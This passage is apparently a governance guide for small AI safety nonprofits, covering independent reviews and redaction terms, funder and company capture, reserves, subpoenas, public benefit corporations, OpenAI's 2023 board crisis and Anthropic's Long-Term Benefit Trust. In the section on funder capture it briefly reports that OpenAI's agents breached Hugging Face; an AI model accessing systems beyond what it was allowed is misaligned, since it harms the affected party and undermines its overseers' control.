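Two of METR's reports show how such rights work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic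 said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

The review that Anthropic could have vetoed therefore came out complete, while the later one had large gaps. This probably had more to do with the material than the contracts, since the October reviewers worked only from a risk report and the November team saw internal research data. Readers know what happened in both cases because METR was allowed to tell them. In November it also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Letting reviewers disclose redactions puts very little burden on the organisation under review, and without that right readers can't tell a complete report from a censored one.

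OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods, which can delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions, but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

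Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

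The limits on talking to staff drew some of the sharpest criticism. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

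Evaluators who need a company's permission for their next assessment can't easily insist on better terms. The example group is commissioning its own review, so it can offer them from the start:

1. **Control.** The reviewers write the report. Neither the leadership nor any funder can veto it.
2. **Redactions.** The chief executive can ask to remove personal data, security details, hazardous findings and information that a partner supplied in confidence. Director E decides. An embarrassing conclusion is never a reason.
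3. **Limits.** The reviewers can state what they asked for and didn't get, what E removed, and how much it matters.
4. **Delay.** The group has 30 days to correct errors of fact. It can have up to 90 if someone needs time to fix a security flaw.
5. **Staff.** Reviewers can speak to any employee alone, without approval, and won't name them in the report.
6. **Full copy.** The whole board and the named outsider receive the unredacted report.
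7. **Fees.** Reviewers get half their fee on signing and half on delivery, whatever they conclude. They take no other paid work from the group for two years.

The chief executive should reply in writing within 30 days, accepting each recommendation with a date or rejecting it with a reason. The reviewers can add a short answer, and the group publishes the review, the reply and any answer together. After six months, E checks whether the promised changes have happened.

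The reviewers' report should give the evidence and reasoning behind its conclusions, because calling the plan "sound" would tell readers little. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers don't yet have an agreed way to test whether more capable AI systems might try to escape human control. Reviewers therefore don't know enough to certify a group's plan for preventing this.

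### Earlier reviews of safety groups

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked its technical advisers and outside academics to assess research by MIRI. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its main agenda, which seemed to have little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. It still gave MIRI $500,000.

MIRI's leaders disagreed with the assessment, and their most effective reply was a paper they published that September on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A highly regarded machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably. In 2017, partly because of that review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, although it remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall. One more paper and one more reviewer made a large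 difference, which is a good reason to use several reviewers and to repeat a review when important new results appear.

In 2023, anonymous critics writing as "Omega" published long critiques of Redwood Research and Conjecture, an AI safety company, on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that Redwood had produced too little for the roughly $21 million it had received, lacked senior machine learning researchers and had close ties to its main funder. Redwood's leaders replied in the comments, accepting some points and disputing others. Omega also questioned Conjecture's research, rapid growth and leadership, and included the company's response, which disputed much of the critique.

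Anonymity let the critics write about well-connected people without risking their grants, but readers couldn't check the critics' ties or expertise. Later that year, Redwood published influential work on AI control, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The critics may have judged Redwood too early, or their criticism may have helped. If Redwood had commissioned a review, it could have settled some of the factual disputes, since the reviewers would have seen the internal evidence and readers would have known who they were.

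### Acts that need consent beforehand

A review every two years can't stop something that the chief executive plans to do next week. For that, the group can list acts that nobody may carry out without an outside director's written consent:

- deceiving the public, a funder, a partner or the subjects of an experiment
- breaking a law or a contract, or entering a computer system without permission
- hiding a funder or the original source of a grant
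- releasing findings or tools that could help someone cause serious harm
- secretly recording staff, or paying them to keep quiet about misconduct
- anything the group would defend by arguing that the stakes outweigh an ordinary rule

An outside director's consent can't make an illegal act legal, and a charity's directors have to obey the law, so an outside director asked to approve lawbreaking has to refuse. The rule is still worth having because people may abandon a bad plan once they have to write it down for someone outside their circle.

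Other requests for secrecy may be reasonable. Researchers might need to wait until an experiment ends to tell volunteers that they were talking to an AI, and an ethics committee might approve that. A donor might want anonymity for personal safety, in which case the outside director could learn the donor's name and check that they have no stake in a company the group tests. If the group discovers how to defeat a model's safeguards, it could tell the developer first and later publish the findings without the dangerous details.

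The director should answer within three working days, and a request she hasn't answered by then is refused. She can consult a technical adviser whom the board has named in advance. Until the example group has more outside directors, E should need the named outsider's agreement before she consents, so that the chief executive can't get approval by wearing down one person. The reviewers should read the log of requests. If it is empty after two years, their staff interviews can help show whether anyone wanted to do these things but didn't ask.

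#### A test against the Stop AI case

Such a list would have been hard to use at Stop AI. Its members had openly broken the law by blocking entrances to OpenAI's offices as civil disobedience, and they relied on a commitment to nonviolence to limit what they would do. In November 2025, one of its co-founders allegedly assaulted a colleague who had refused him access to the group's money.

According to the group's public statement, members met him later that day, and he accepted responsibility. They kept him from accessing the funds, expelled him, and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. They were in contact with him until the evening of Thursday 20 November and didn't think he posed an immediate threat. On Friday morning they found his home unlocked and no sign of him, and alerted security staff at the major AI companies. WIRED reported that OpenAI told employees in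 San Francisco to stay inside that afternoon, after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI.

A rule requiring an outside director's consent wouldn't have prevented the alleged assault, since a person who has given up on nonviolence won't ask for permission. It helped more that another member controlled the money and that members were willing to report a co-founder to the police and publicly disown him.

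But his own colleagues judged that he posed no immediate threat, and they did so in the days after a shocking event. The example group could add a standing instruction that anyone who learns of violence, or a credible threat of it, calls the police and an outside director the same day. The director would then decide who else to warn, because she is less likely than a colleague to be friends with the person involved.

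### Using AI as a reviewer

An AI model could read the example group's files for a tiny fraction of the reviewers' $12,000, but it may not be able to judge a research plan well. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50% on average and would reach 60% on 92 pairs about one time in 25. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) describes a November rerun in which newer models did no better, with two scoring near chance and one below it.

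AI is more useful for work that a person can check. A model can compare every number in the last three grant reports with the underlying data, rerun the analysis code, and list assumptions that the written plan leaves out. This might save the methods reviewer a day, which she could use to check a second result. The group should keep confidential files away from any model made by a developer it evaluates, and let the three reviewers judge the premises and means.

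## Keeping funders and AI companies from capturing the checks

Anyone who knows AI safety well enough to review a group's plan will probably also hope for a grant, contract or job from someone the review could annoy. Directors, auditors and ombudspersons can have similar hopes. A check is captured when it comes to serve those it was meant to restrain, which seldom takes a bribe. A reviewer might leave out one paragraph this year and another next year, each time for a reason that seems sensible.

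### Four routes to capture

| Route | How it works | Early sign | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Whoever pays for the check, or for the group, could stop paying | Staff ask how a funder will react before they ask whether a finding is right | Payment in advance for a fixed term; reserves |
| Access | A company could withdraw its models, data or cooperation | A draft becomes milder after the company reads it, with no new evidence | Buy access where possible; test several companies' models; publish refusals |
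| Careers and friendship | The checker wants a job with the people under scrutiny, or likes them | Departing staff keep joining the company or funder they used to assess | Reassign anyone in job talks; have an unconnected person read the evidence |
| Appointments | The people under scrutiny choose the checker | A seat stays empty after its last holder asked awkward questions | Fixed terms; outsiders choose the successor |

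These signs can have innocent explanations, such as a company finding a real mistake in the draft. The example group could keep each draft it sends to a company, record the reason for every later change, and have an outside director compare a few drafts with the published versions twice a year.

Staff moves can connect organisations that look separate. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff. Such moves are common in a small field, and this one isn't evidence against the investigation. But Redwood and METR probably don't provide two independent opinions.

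Capture through appointments is easiest to see at a much larger organisation. The OpenAI Foundation oversees OpenAI's business, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that all but one of the Foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. This means that nearly the same people would have to catch any mistake the company's directors made.

### Power without a seat

Suppose the foundation tells the chair of the example group that it would be more comfortable renewing its grant if the head of research left. The foundation has no vote, but the directors know that the group would lose six or seven of its eight jobs without the donor behind both the foundation and the regranting fund. They may well give in, which would let the funder dismiss someone as effectively as a board could.

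The funder also faces fewer restraints than a board. Directors must act in the charity's interests, and they vote at meetings where someone takes minutes. A grant officer works for the funder and can ask for the same decision by phone, without giving a reason. Sometimes the chief executive guesses what the funder wants and does it without being asked.

The comparison is imperfect because a funder can't sign the group's contracts or choose its directors unless the board lets it, and the board can refuse if it is willing to let the group shrink. A funder that wants a particular kind of research may also have few other groups it could pay to do it.

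Outsiders can't easily tell how a funder uses its power, because a refusal looks much the same whatever the motive. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. She has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient may instead have thought the campaign was unlikely to work. Written reasons for refusals would help applicants judge such suspicions, though a funder could still leave out its real motive.

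A funder's power can also restrain a bad leader. If the example group's chief executive overstates a result and his friends on the board do nothing, the foundation can demand the raw data within a week and stop paying until it arrives. This might be the best remedy staff have. Harris and colleagues found a link between restricted donations and fewer thefts, which fits this view. A group that shielded itself completely from its funders could also shield its chief executive from this check.

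The grant agreement can keep most of this benefit by allowing the foundation to suspend payments over the group's conduct but not its conclusions. Grounds for suspension could include theft, deception, retaliation against staff or refusal of an agreed check, but not a finding the foundation disliked or criticism of a company in which it has an interest. The foundation would send any request about a member of staff or a finding to every director in writing. The outsider named in the ombudsperson's contract would settle disputes over whether a suspension was fair. The foundation could still decline to renew the grant and give a false reason, so the group also needs enough money to survive without it.

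### Surviving the loss of the main funder

The time a group has left after losing its main funder depends on its reserve, which is money that no donor has restricted to a particular use:

months left = reserve / (monthly spending − remaining monthly income)

The example group spends about $167,000 a month. Without its main funder, it would receive about $33,000 a month, which is about $133,000 less than it spends. An exit grant is a final payment that the funder promises in advance to make if it decides not to renew. The table is based on an exit grant of $800,000, or half a year of the main funder's support.

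| Money available when the funder leaves | Spending unchanged | Spending halved at once |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (three months' spending) | 3.75 months | 10 months |
| $1 million (six months' spending) | 7.5 months | 20 months |
| $500,000 and the exit grant | 9.75 months | 26 months |

The last column is optimistic because staff have notice periods and a lease may run for another year. A director who planned only for the foundation's departure would expect $500,000 to last five months rather than 3.75.

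The example group would need five years to build a $500,000 reserve by saving 5% of its income each year. It could instead ask the foundation for a single grant to the reserve. The foundation may dislike giving money that will sit in a bank, but the group could then use the reserve to cover its expenses if it refuses a funder's demands.

A small group's emergency reserve would be safer in cash or short-term government bonds than in AI stocks. TNW argues that money for outside scrutiny increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations, because donors' wealth does. A fall in AI shares could then shrink a reserve invested in them just as donors cut their grants. Epoch AI, which holds semiconductor and AI stocks, argues that gains on them would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most, but for an emergency reserve the risk of a fall seems more important.

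A three-year grant gives the funder fewer chances to threaten non-renewal, but only if the payments don't depend on a fresh approval each year. The funder's influence will grow again as the third year approaches, so the two sides should agree on the exit grant at the start. They could make it cancellable for proven theft or deception.

Caps on funding from any one source seem stricter, but they are hard to introduce suddenly. GiveWell, a much larger organisation that recommends charities to donors, limits any one donor to 20% of its operating budget. If the example group adopted even a 50% cap tomorrow, it could accept only $400,000 from its main funder, to match the $400,000 its other donors give. Its income would fall to $800,000, enough for three people. It could aim instead for a cap of 70% in two years and 60% in four. If its budget stayed the same, it would need to raise $200,000 a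 year more from other sources than it does now within two years, and $400,000 more within four.

Funding for the checks themselves is easier to move to another source. After a bad year, a chief executive may be tempted to cut the ombudsperson or postpone the strategy review. The two donors who each give 10% could pay for three years of both in advance. Their reputations depend less on the group than the foundation's does, so they may be more willing to hear bad news about it, though they may also follow it less closely.

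### How METR changed its funding rules

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but in a 2025 fundraising post it said it was now open to donations from their employees. It excluded senior decision-makers and required employee donations to stay below half of its funding.

The exclusion kept company leaders from using their own money to reward or punish METR. The limit meant that METR could lose every donor from the companies and still keep at least half its income. But employees of the same company usually own its shares, so a damaging report that halved the share price could make hundreds of donors poorer, and perhaps angrier, on the same day. For a group that assesses their employer, getting 49% of its income from these donors is therefore closer to relying on one large donor than on hundreds of small ones.

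By March 2026, METR had told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about managing risk. It added that it was generally much stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. This rule kept METR from having to criticise its donors' work, but METR still had to judge case by case whether to accept money from an engineer elsewhere in an AI company.

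METR now accepts no donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. This rule is easier to apply than one limited to senior employees, because nobody has to decide who counts as senior. The words "at the direction of" also appear to cover gifts that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity until the donor suggests where to send it.

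Some company wealth could still reach METR, because the wording doesn't mention outside investors or former employees who kept their shares. It also seems to allow an employee to give to a pooled fund that later chooses METR without consulting the donor, and METR's supporters include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy. Enforcement may rely partly on donors' honesty, since METR's *Why donate?* recommends giving through a website that combines donations before passing them on.

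The stricter rule of refusing employees' money could also make METR's own researchers more likely to leave for AI companies. METR said in its 2025 post that hiring was its main constraint and that these companies were offering rapidly rising pay. The rule could therefore slightly reduce the companies' influence through money while increasing their influence through careers. METR was probably still right to refuse, because a reader can check a published ban on donations but not whether a donation affected someone's judgement.

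METR also makes "significant" use of free tokens, the units companies use to meter model use, for evaluations, research and engineering. In 2025 it listed free model access among its conflicting incentives. A company that can't cut a grant could still make METR's work slower and more expensive by withdrawing that access. An earlier METR post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, also said that METR's auditing work depended partly on companies' willingness to give it the necessary access.

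Donors could reduce this dependence by paying for tokens at the public price. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient gave Epoch AI a separate $600,000 for computing. But METR would still need a company's permission to test its unreleased models, which may matter most.

A smaller group can at least estimate the dollar value of such gifts. If the example group used $300,000 of free tokens a year from one company, that company would supply 13% of the group's resources, counting the tokens as income. That is more than either of the group's smaller donors gives, and it belongs on the map of ties.

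### Where other groups draw the line

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. Apollo doesn't let its pay depend on the result, and it refuses other grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A fee has the advantage of appearing on an invoice and ending with the contract, while free tokens can become part of everyday work without anyone adding them up. But Apollo may still want the same client next year, which brings back the client-pays problem.

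Epoch AI also does paid work for AI companies, and its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. When it chooses projects, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. Those fees tie Epoch financially to companies whose models it measures, but they give it some income that doesn't come from Coefficient. Epoch lists roughly $50.1 million in donations with amounts, leaving out smaller gifts. Coefficient gave $47.8 million, or about 96%, of that total. Of Coefficient's money, $22.7 million arrived in October 2026.

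The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, takes no money from for-profit organisations. It relies on philanthropic organisations and individual donors, and refuses any money it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. Read literally, the ban on for-profit money would rule out a donation from Anthropic but not one from an Anthropic engineer or from the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Someone would have to decide whether those gifts compromised IAPS's independence. IAPS answers to the board of its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, which could make that decision with less at stake than staff whose salaries the gift would pay.

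GovAI has a similar ban on donations from for-profit organisations, and also accepts money from individuals. When it wrote its policy, most of its funding had come from Open Philanthropy, which recommended another $2.8 million in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025). The ban also didn't remove company ties, since Allan Dafoe, who chaired GovAI's advisory board at the time, worked at DeepMind. GovAI acknowledged that such dual roles needed care and relied on recusal. It later dealt with this tie by forming its own board of five directors, none of whom works at a frontier AI company, going by the jobs GovAI lists for them.

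The best approach for a small group depends first on its work. An evaluator has good reason to copy METR's ban on employee donations. A group that publishes general statistics about AI can more safely sell its work to companies, as Epoch does, if it discloses every contract and no single client provides much of its budget. Many groups still have no public rule. In March, Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published conflict-of-interest policies on donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

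### Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

Groups without a rule have little time left to write one. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many of the company's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

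The amounts are uncertain. In March, Transformer estimated the co-founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, based on Anthropic's February valuation. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. A group shouldn't hire people based on gifts it only expects. Some nonprofits did so after the FTX Foundation promised them grants, and they never received the money.

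One argument for accepting these donations is that they would reduce the field's reliance on Coefficient. If 20 Anthropic employees each gave the example group $20,000 a year, its income would rise to $2.4 million and its main funder's share would fall from 80% to 67%. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it so well. The money should also be safer to spend than FTX's was. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, argued that courts wouldn't take back donations of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed.

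But these new donors would share an interest in one company. Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, has written that its employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company. A reviewer criticising Anthropic would then know that the report could make its own donors poorer. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. A nonprofit holding donated Anthropic shares would have such an interest, and it is debatable whether a cash gift from an employee should count as one.

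Donations can also change the field without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose one group thinks companies can develop AI safely with better tests, and another wants them to stop. Anthropic's employees might honestly prefer the first group. After five years of their gifts, that group could have 50 staff while the other still has five, even if nobody had softened a report. A ban at one evaluator can't prevent this. Donors could reduce the effect by reserving some money for their critics and letting people outside the industry choose the recipients.

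Groups with looser ties to Anthropic have already drawn public suspicion. Crozier (2026) published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* in September, before most of the company's employees could give away their shares. Nolan reported that some people in AI safety also see Anthropic as a threat, so a group that takes money from Anthropic employees could lose credibility with critics inside the field as well as outside it.

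Pollard reports that Anthropic matches employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own. A group that bans company money but accepts an employee's shares could therefore also receive shares from the company.

The example group tests AI companies' models, so it should refuse all of this money. A group that trains researchers or studies law, and doesn't assess companies, could reasonably accept some of it on these terms:

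- Staff of any one AI company, and foundations they control, together give no more than 10% of income.
- The group declines the company's match.
- It sells donated shares at once.
- It publishes the total received from each company's staff every year.
- If it later starts to assess a company, it first stops taking money from that company's staff and waits a year.

Information about ties to earlier investors also needs updating. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna said the couple moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally. A group with a Coefficient grant might still ask who controls that nonprofit and whether any of its money will go to AI safety.

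### A shared fund for assessors

Company money is less dangerous if the company can't choose who receives it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels the paper cites ($19 billion to $100 billion per company).

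An independent nonprofit would run the fund and decide who qualifies as an assessor. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. The fund would do for AI assessments much of what the central pool did for factory audits in Gujarat.

The fund would still leave some ways to capture assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, convene the founding members and provide the first money. If the Forum also chose the fund's directors, the companies would control the people who appoint assessors instead of controlling the assessors directly. The fund could also become every assessor's main funder, so an assessor that annoyed the directors might have no other source of money. Koivula and Tlaie both had fellowships at organisations that work on AI risk, and Tlaie's was at SaferAI,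 which rates AI companies, so they know the problem well but may also have some interest in the solution.

A fund paid for by AI companies would be more independent if the companies committed their payments for five years, with no right to stop them after a bad report, and if universities, consumer groups and governments appointed most of its directors. The fund should also pay for ordinary model access, so that assessors don't have to accept it as a gift. Until such a fund exists, foundations could set up a smaller version, although they would need to keep it separate from their own grant decisions.

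### Takeovers and legal demands

Outsiders can also try to take control of a group openly. A charity has no shares to buy, so they have to win seats on its board. At the example group, three directors make a quorum, so two could win a vote if only three attend. If the bylaws don't limit the number of directors, those two could appoint three allies and control five votes out of eight. An outsider might also offer to rescue the group in exchange for seats once its reserve has run out.

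The bylaws can prevent a quick takeover. They could cap the size of the board and require 14 days' notice and a majority of all directors in office for any vote to add or remove directors. They could also require the named outsider's agreement before the board changes the charity's purposes or gives away a large part of its assets. If the group has voting members, the bylaws could make new ones wait six months before their first vote. The board shouldn't apply these extra requirements to dismissing the chief executive, because they would protect him too.

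Legal demands can hurt a group without changing who runs it. In 2025, OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure. It sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, and suggested that they had connections to Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

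One was The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that OpenAI demanded to know every source of the group's funding, with dates and amounts, and to see its documents on OpenAI's governance. Johnston said the group had received less than $75,000 the year before. A $20,000 legal bill would have been more than a quarter of that. He later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, at least one of them because of the dispute.

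Free legal help saved Encode, a policy nonprofit with three staff, thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, according to its general counsel. The subpoena it received also asked for documents about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had worked on.

OpenAI executive Jason Kwon replied that Encode had opposed the restructuring in a brief filed in Musk's case, and that the other groups' opposition raised the possibility that Musk was behind them. The Decoder reported that he described the subpoenas as a way to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that an OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, accused the groups of evading the question of "who is really funding them". It was reasonable to ask whether a rival had paid for a campaign, but the requests for every donor and years of strategy documents went well beyond that. In August 2025, a judge said the court was reconsidering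 the scope of what it had allowed. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the nonprofits had already spent time dealing with the subpoenas.

Politicians make similar claims about funders. In a July 2026 letter, six members of Congress asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that campaign on AI (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They were mainly concerned about money connected to China and other adversaries, and they asked whether some groups should register as foreign agents. Two months earlier, a House committee asked three nonprofits outside AI safety about their links to the donor Neville Roy Singham and raised concerns about their work as fiscal sponsors, according to ICNL, which follows laws affecting nonprofits. An AI safety group with a foreign donor could face the same questions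 even if that donor has no ties to China.

Good governance can make a subpoena easier to answer, though it can't prevent one. The example group could publish each institutional funder's name, amount and dates, and keep grant agreements that bar funders from directing its findings or campaigns. Individual donors need more care, because publishing their names could expose them to pressure too. For them, the group could publish totals and confirm privately to a journalist or a court that a particular person isn't a donor.

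A group should buy insurance before it publishes criticism of a large company, and choose a lawyer before it needs one. It should name confidential sources in as few documents as possible. The Midas Project's files included private conversations with former OpenAI employees, which a broad subpoena could have exposed. A group can delete old notes on a regular schedule, but it must stop as soon as it expects a legal dispute, because destroying evidence then could be a crime.

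## Adapting the checks to small companies

A company is easier to take over than a charity, because anyone who buys most of its voting shares can usually choose its directors. Some safety groups accept that risk because a company can raise money from investors and pay staff partly in shares.

The change affects everyone who might act as a check. Shareholders elect the directors, so an outside director keeps her seat only as long as they want her. Founders often give their own shares extra votes, which protects them from investors and anyone else who might restrain them. Staff own shares or options, so they can lose money if a finding drives away a customer. Investors want growth, and *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms usually insist on board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra rights.

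Outsiders also see less of a private company than of a nonprofit, because it publishes no tax return and no attorney general supervises it as a charity. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, who says it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much.

Audits, conflict-of-interest rules, ombudspersons and strategy reviews work in much the same way in a company. The board needs more adapting.

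### What a public benefit corporation must do

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with the state, names a public purpose. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups incorporate, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and its purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

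The duty mainly protects directors who already want to put safety first. If they delay a risky product and an investor sues, they can reply that the law required them to consider more than profit. The duty gives outsiders almost no way to make reluctant directors do the same. Under Delaware law, people harmed by a PBC can't sue over how its directors balanced profit against other interests. Shareholders can, but only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Courts will usually accept an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or have anyone check it.

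Suppose the example group becomes a PBC that sells tests of AI models, and its chief executive softens a finding to keep a customer. The founders own 80% of the shares, an investor owns 19% and the staff own 1%. If the founders and the investor accept the decision, nobody else has enough shares to sue. The company therefore needs directors who would object and a charter that gives them the power to object.

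### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had that power. They sat on the board of a nonprofit that controlled the business, so investors couldn't vote them out. On 17 November 2023, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman as chair. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who was then also a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity.

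The board's public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Toner gave some in a 2024 podcast interview. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. By her account, the board could dismiss its chief executive but relied on him for much of the information it needed to judge him. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal.

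The decision lasted less than a week. Fan and Nguyen cite Brockman's account that Mira Murati was the only senior manager who knew beforehand. The board made her interim chief executive. By the next day, sources were telling reporters that the board was seeking Altman's return because of pressure from investors and employees. On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati, threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on the board.

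The staff risked little by making that threat, because Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Many also owned equity that would have lost value if OpenAI had collapsed. The directors could have refused to give in and kept their legal authority over a company reduced to about 30 people.

But the staff also had reason to distrust the board, which had removed a leader they knew without telling them what he had done. Their letter said the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. Employees who can reverse a board's decision might protect a bad leader or save a company from a reckless board.

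A small lab should copy the OpenAI board's power to dismiss the chief executive and its independence from investors. Before voting to dismiss a chief executive, the directors should gather evidence that doesn't come from that person, consult a lawyer who works for the board, find an interim leader who has agreed to serve, and write a statement with a few facts that staff can check. These preparations may have to be secret, since warning more people in advance might have given Sam Altman time to organise against the vote at OpenAI. But the board should explain its decision to staff and the largest investor within an hour of the vote.

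In one respect, a lab of 20 people is more exposed than OpenAI was, since a dismissed founder could start a rival with the lab's five best engineers. But two directors could talk to all 20 employees in a day, which would have been impossible with OpenAI's 700.

Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The chief executive, or someone he designates, still makes the ordinary release decisions, so the committee needs enough information to know when to step in. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, so his loyalties are less divided than those of directors who also sit on the company's board.

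### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives people with no financial stake in the company the right to choose most of its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, has seats for five trustees. The trust holds a single share, called Class T, that pays no money but lets it elect four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust gained this power gradually as the company reached time and funding milestones. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. The founders helped select the first trustees.

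Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, two of the original trustees, served until January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Bahl runs Evidence Action, a global health charity, and Robinson, formerly of Effective Ventures, runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four current trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs.

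The fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left after about seven months to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A small lab could bar its own trustees from working for it until two years after they leave the trust, so that the hope of a job doesn't sway them. At least one trustee should also understand the technology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

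#### An empty seat

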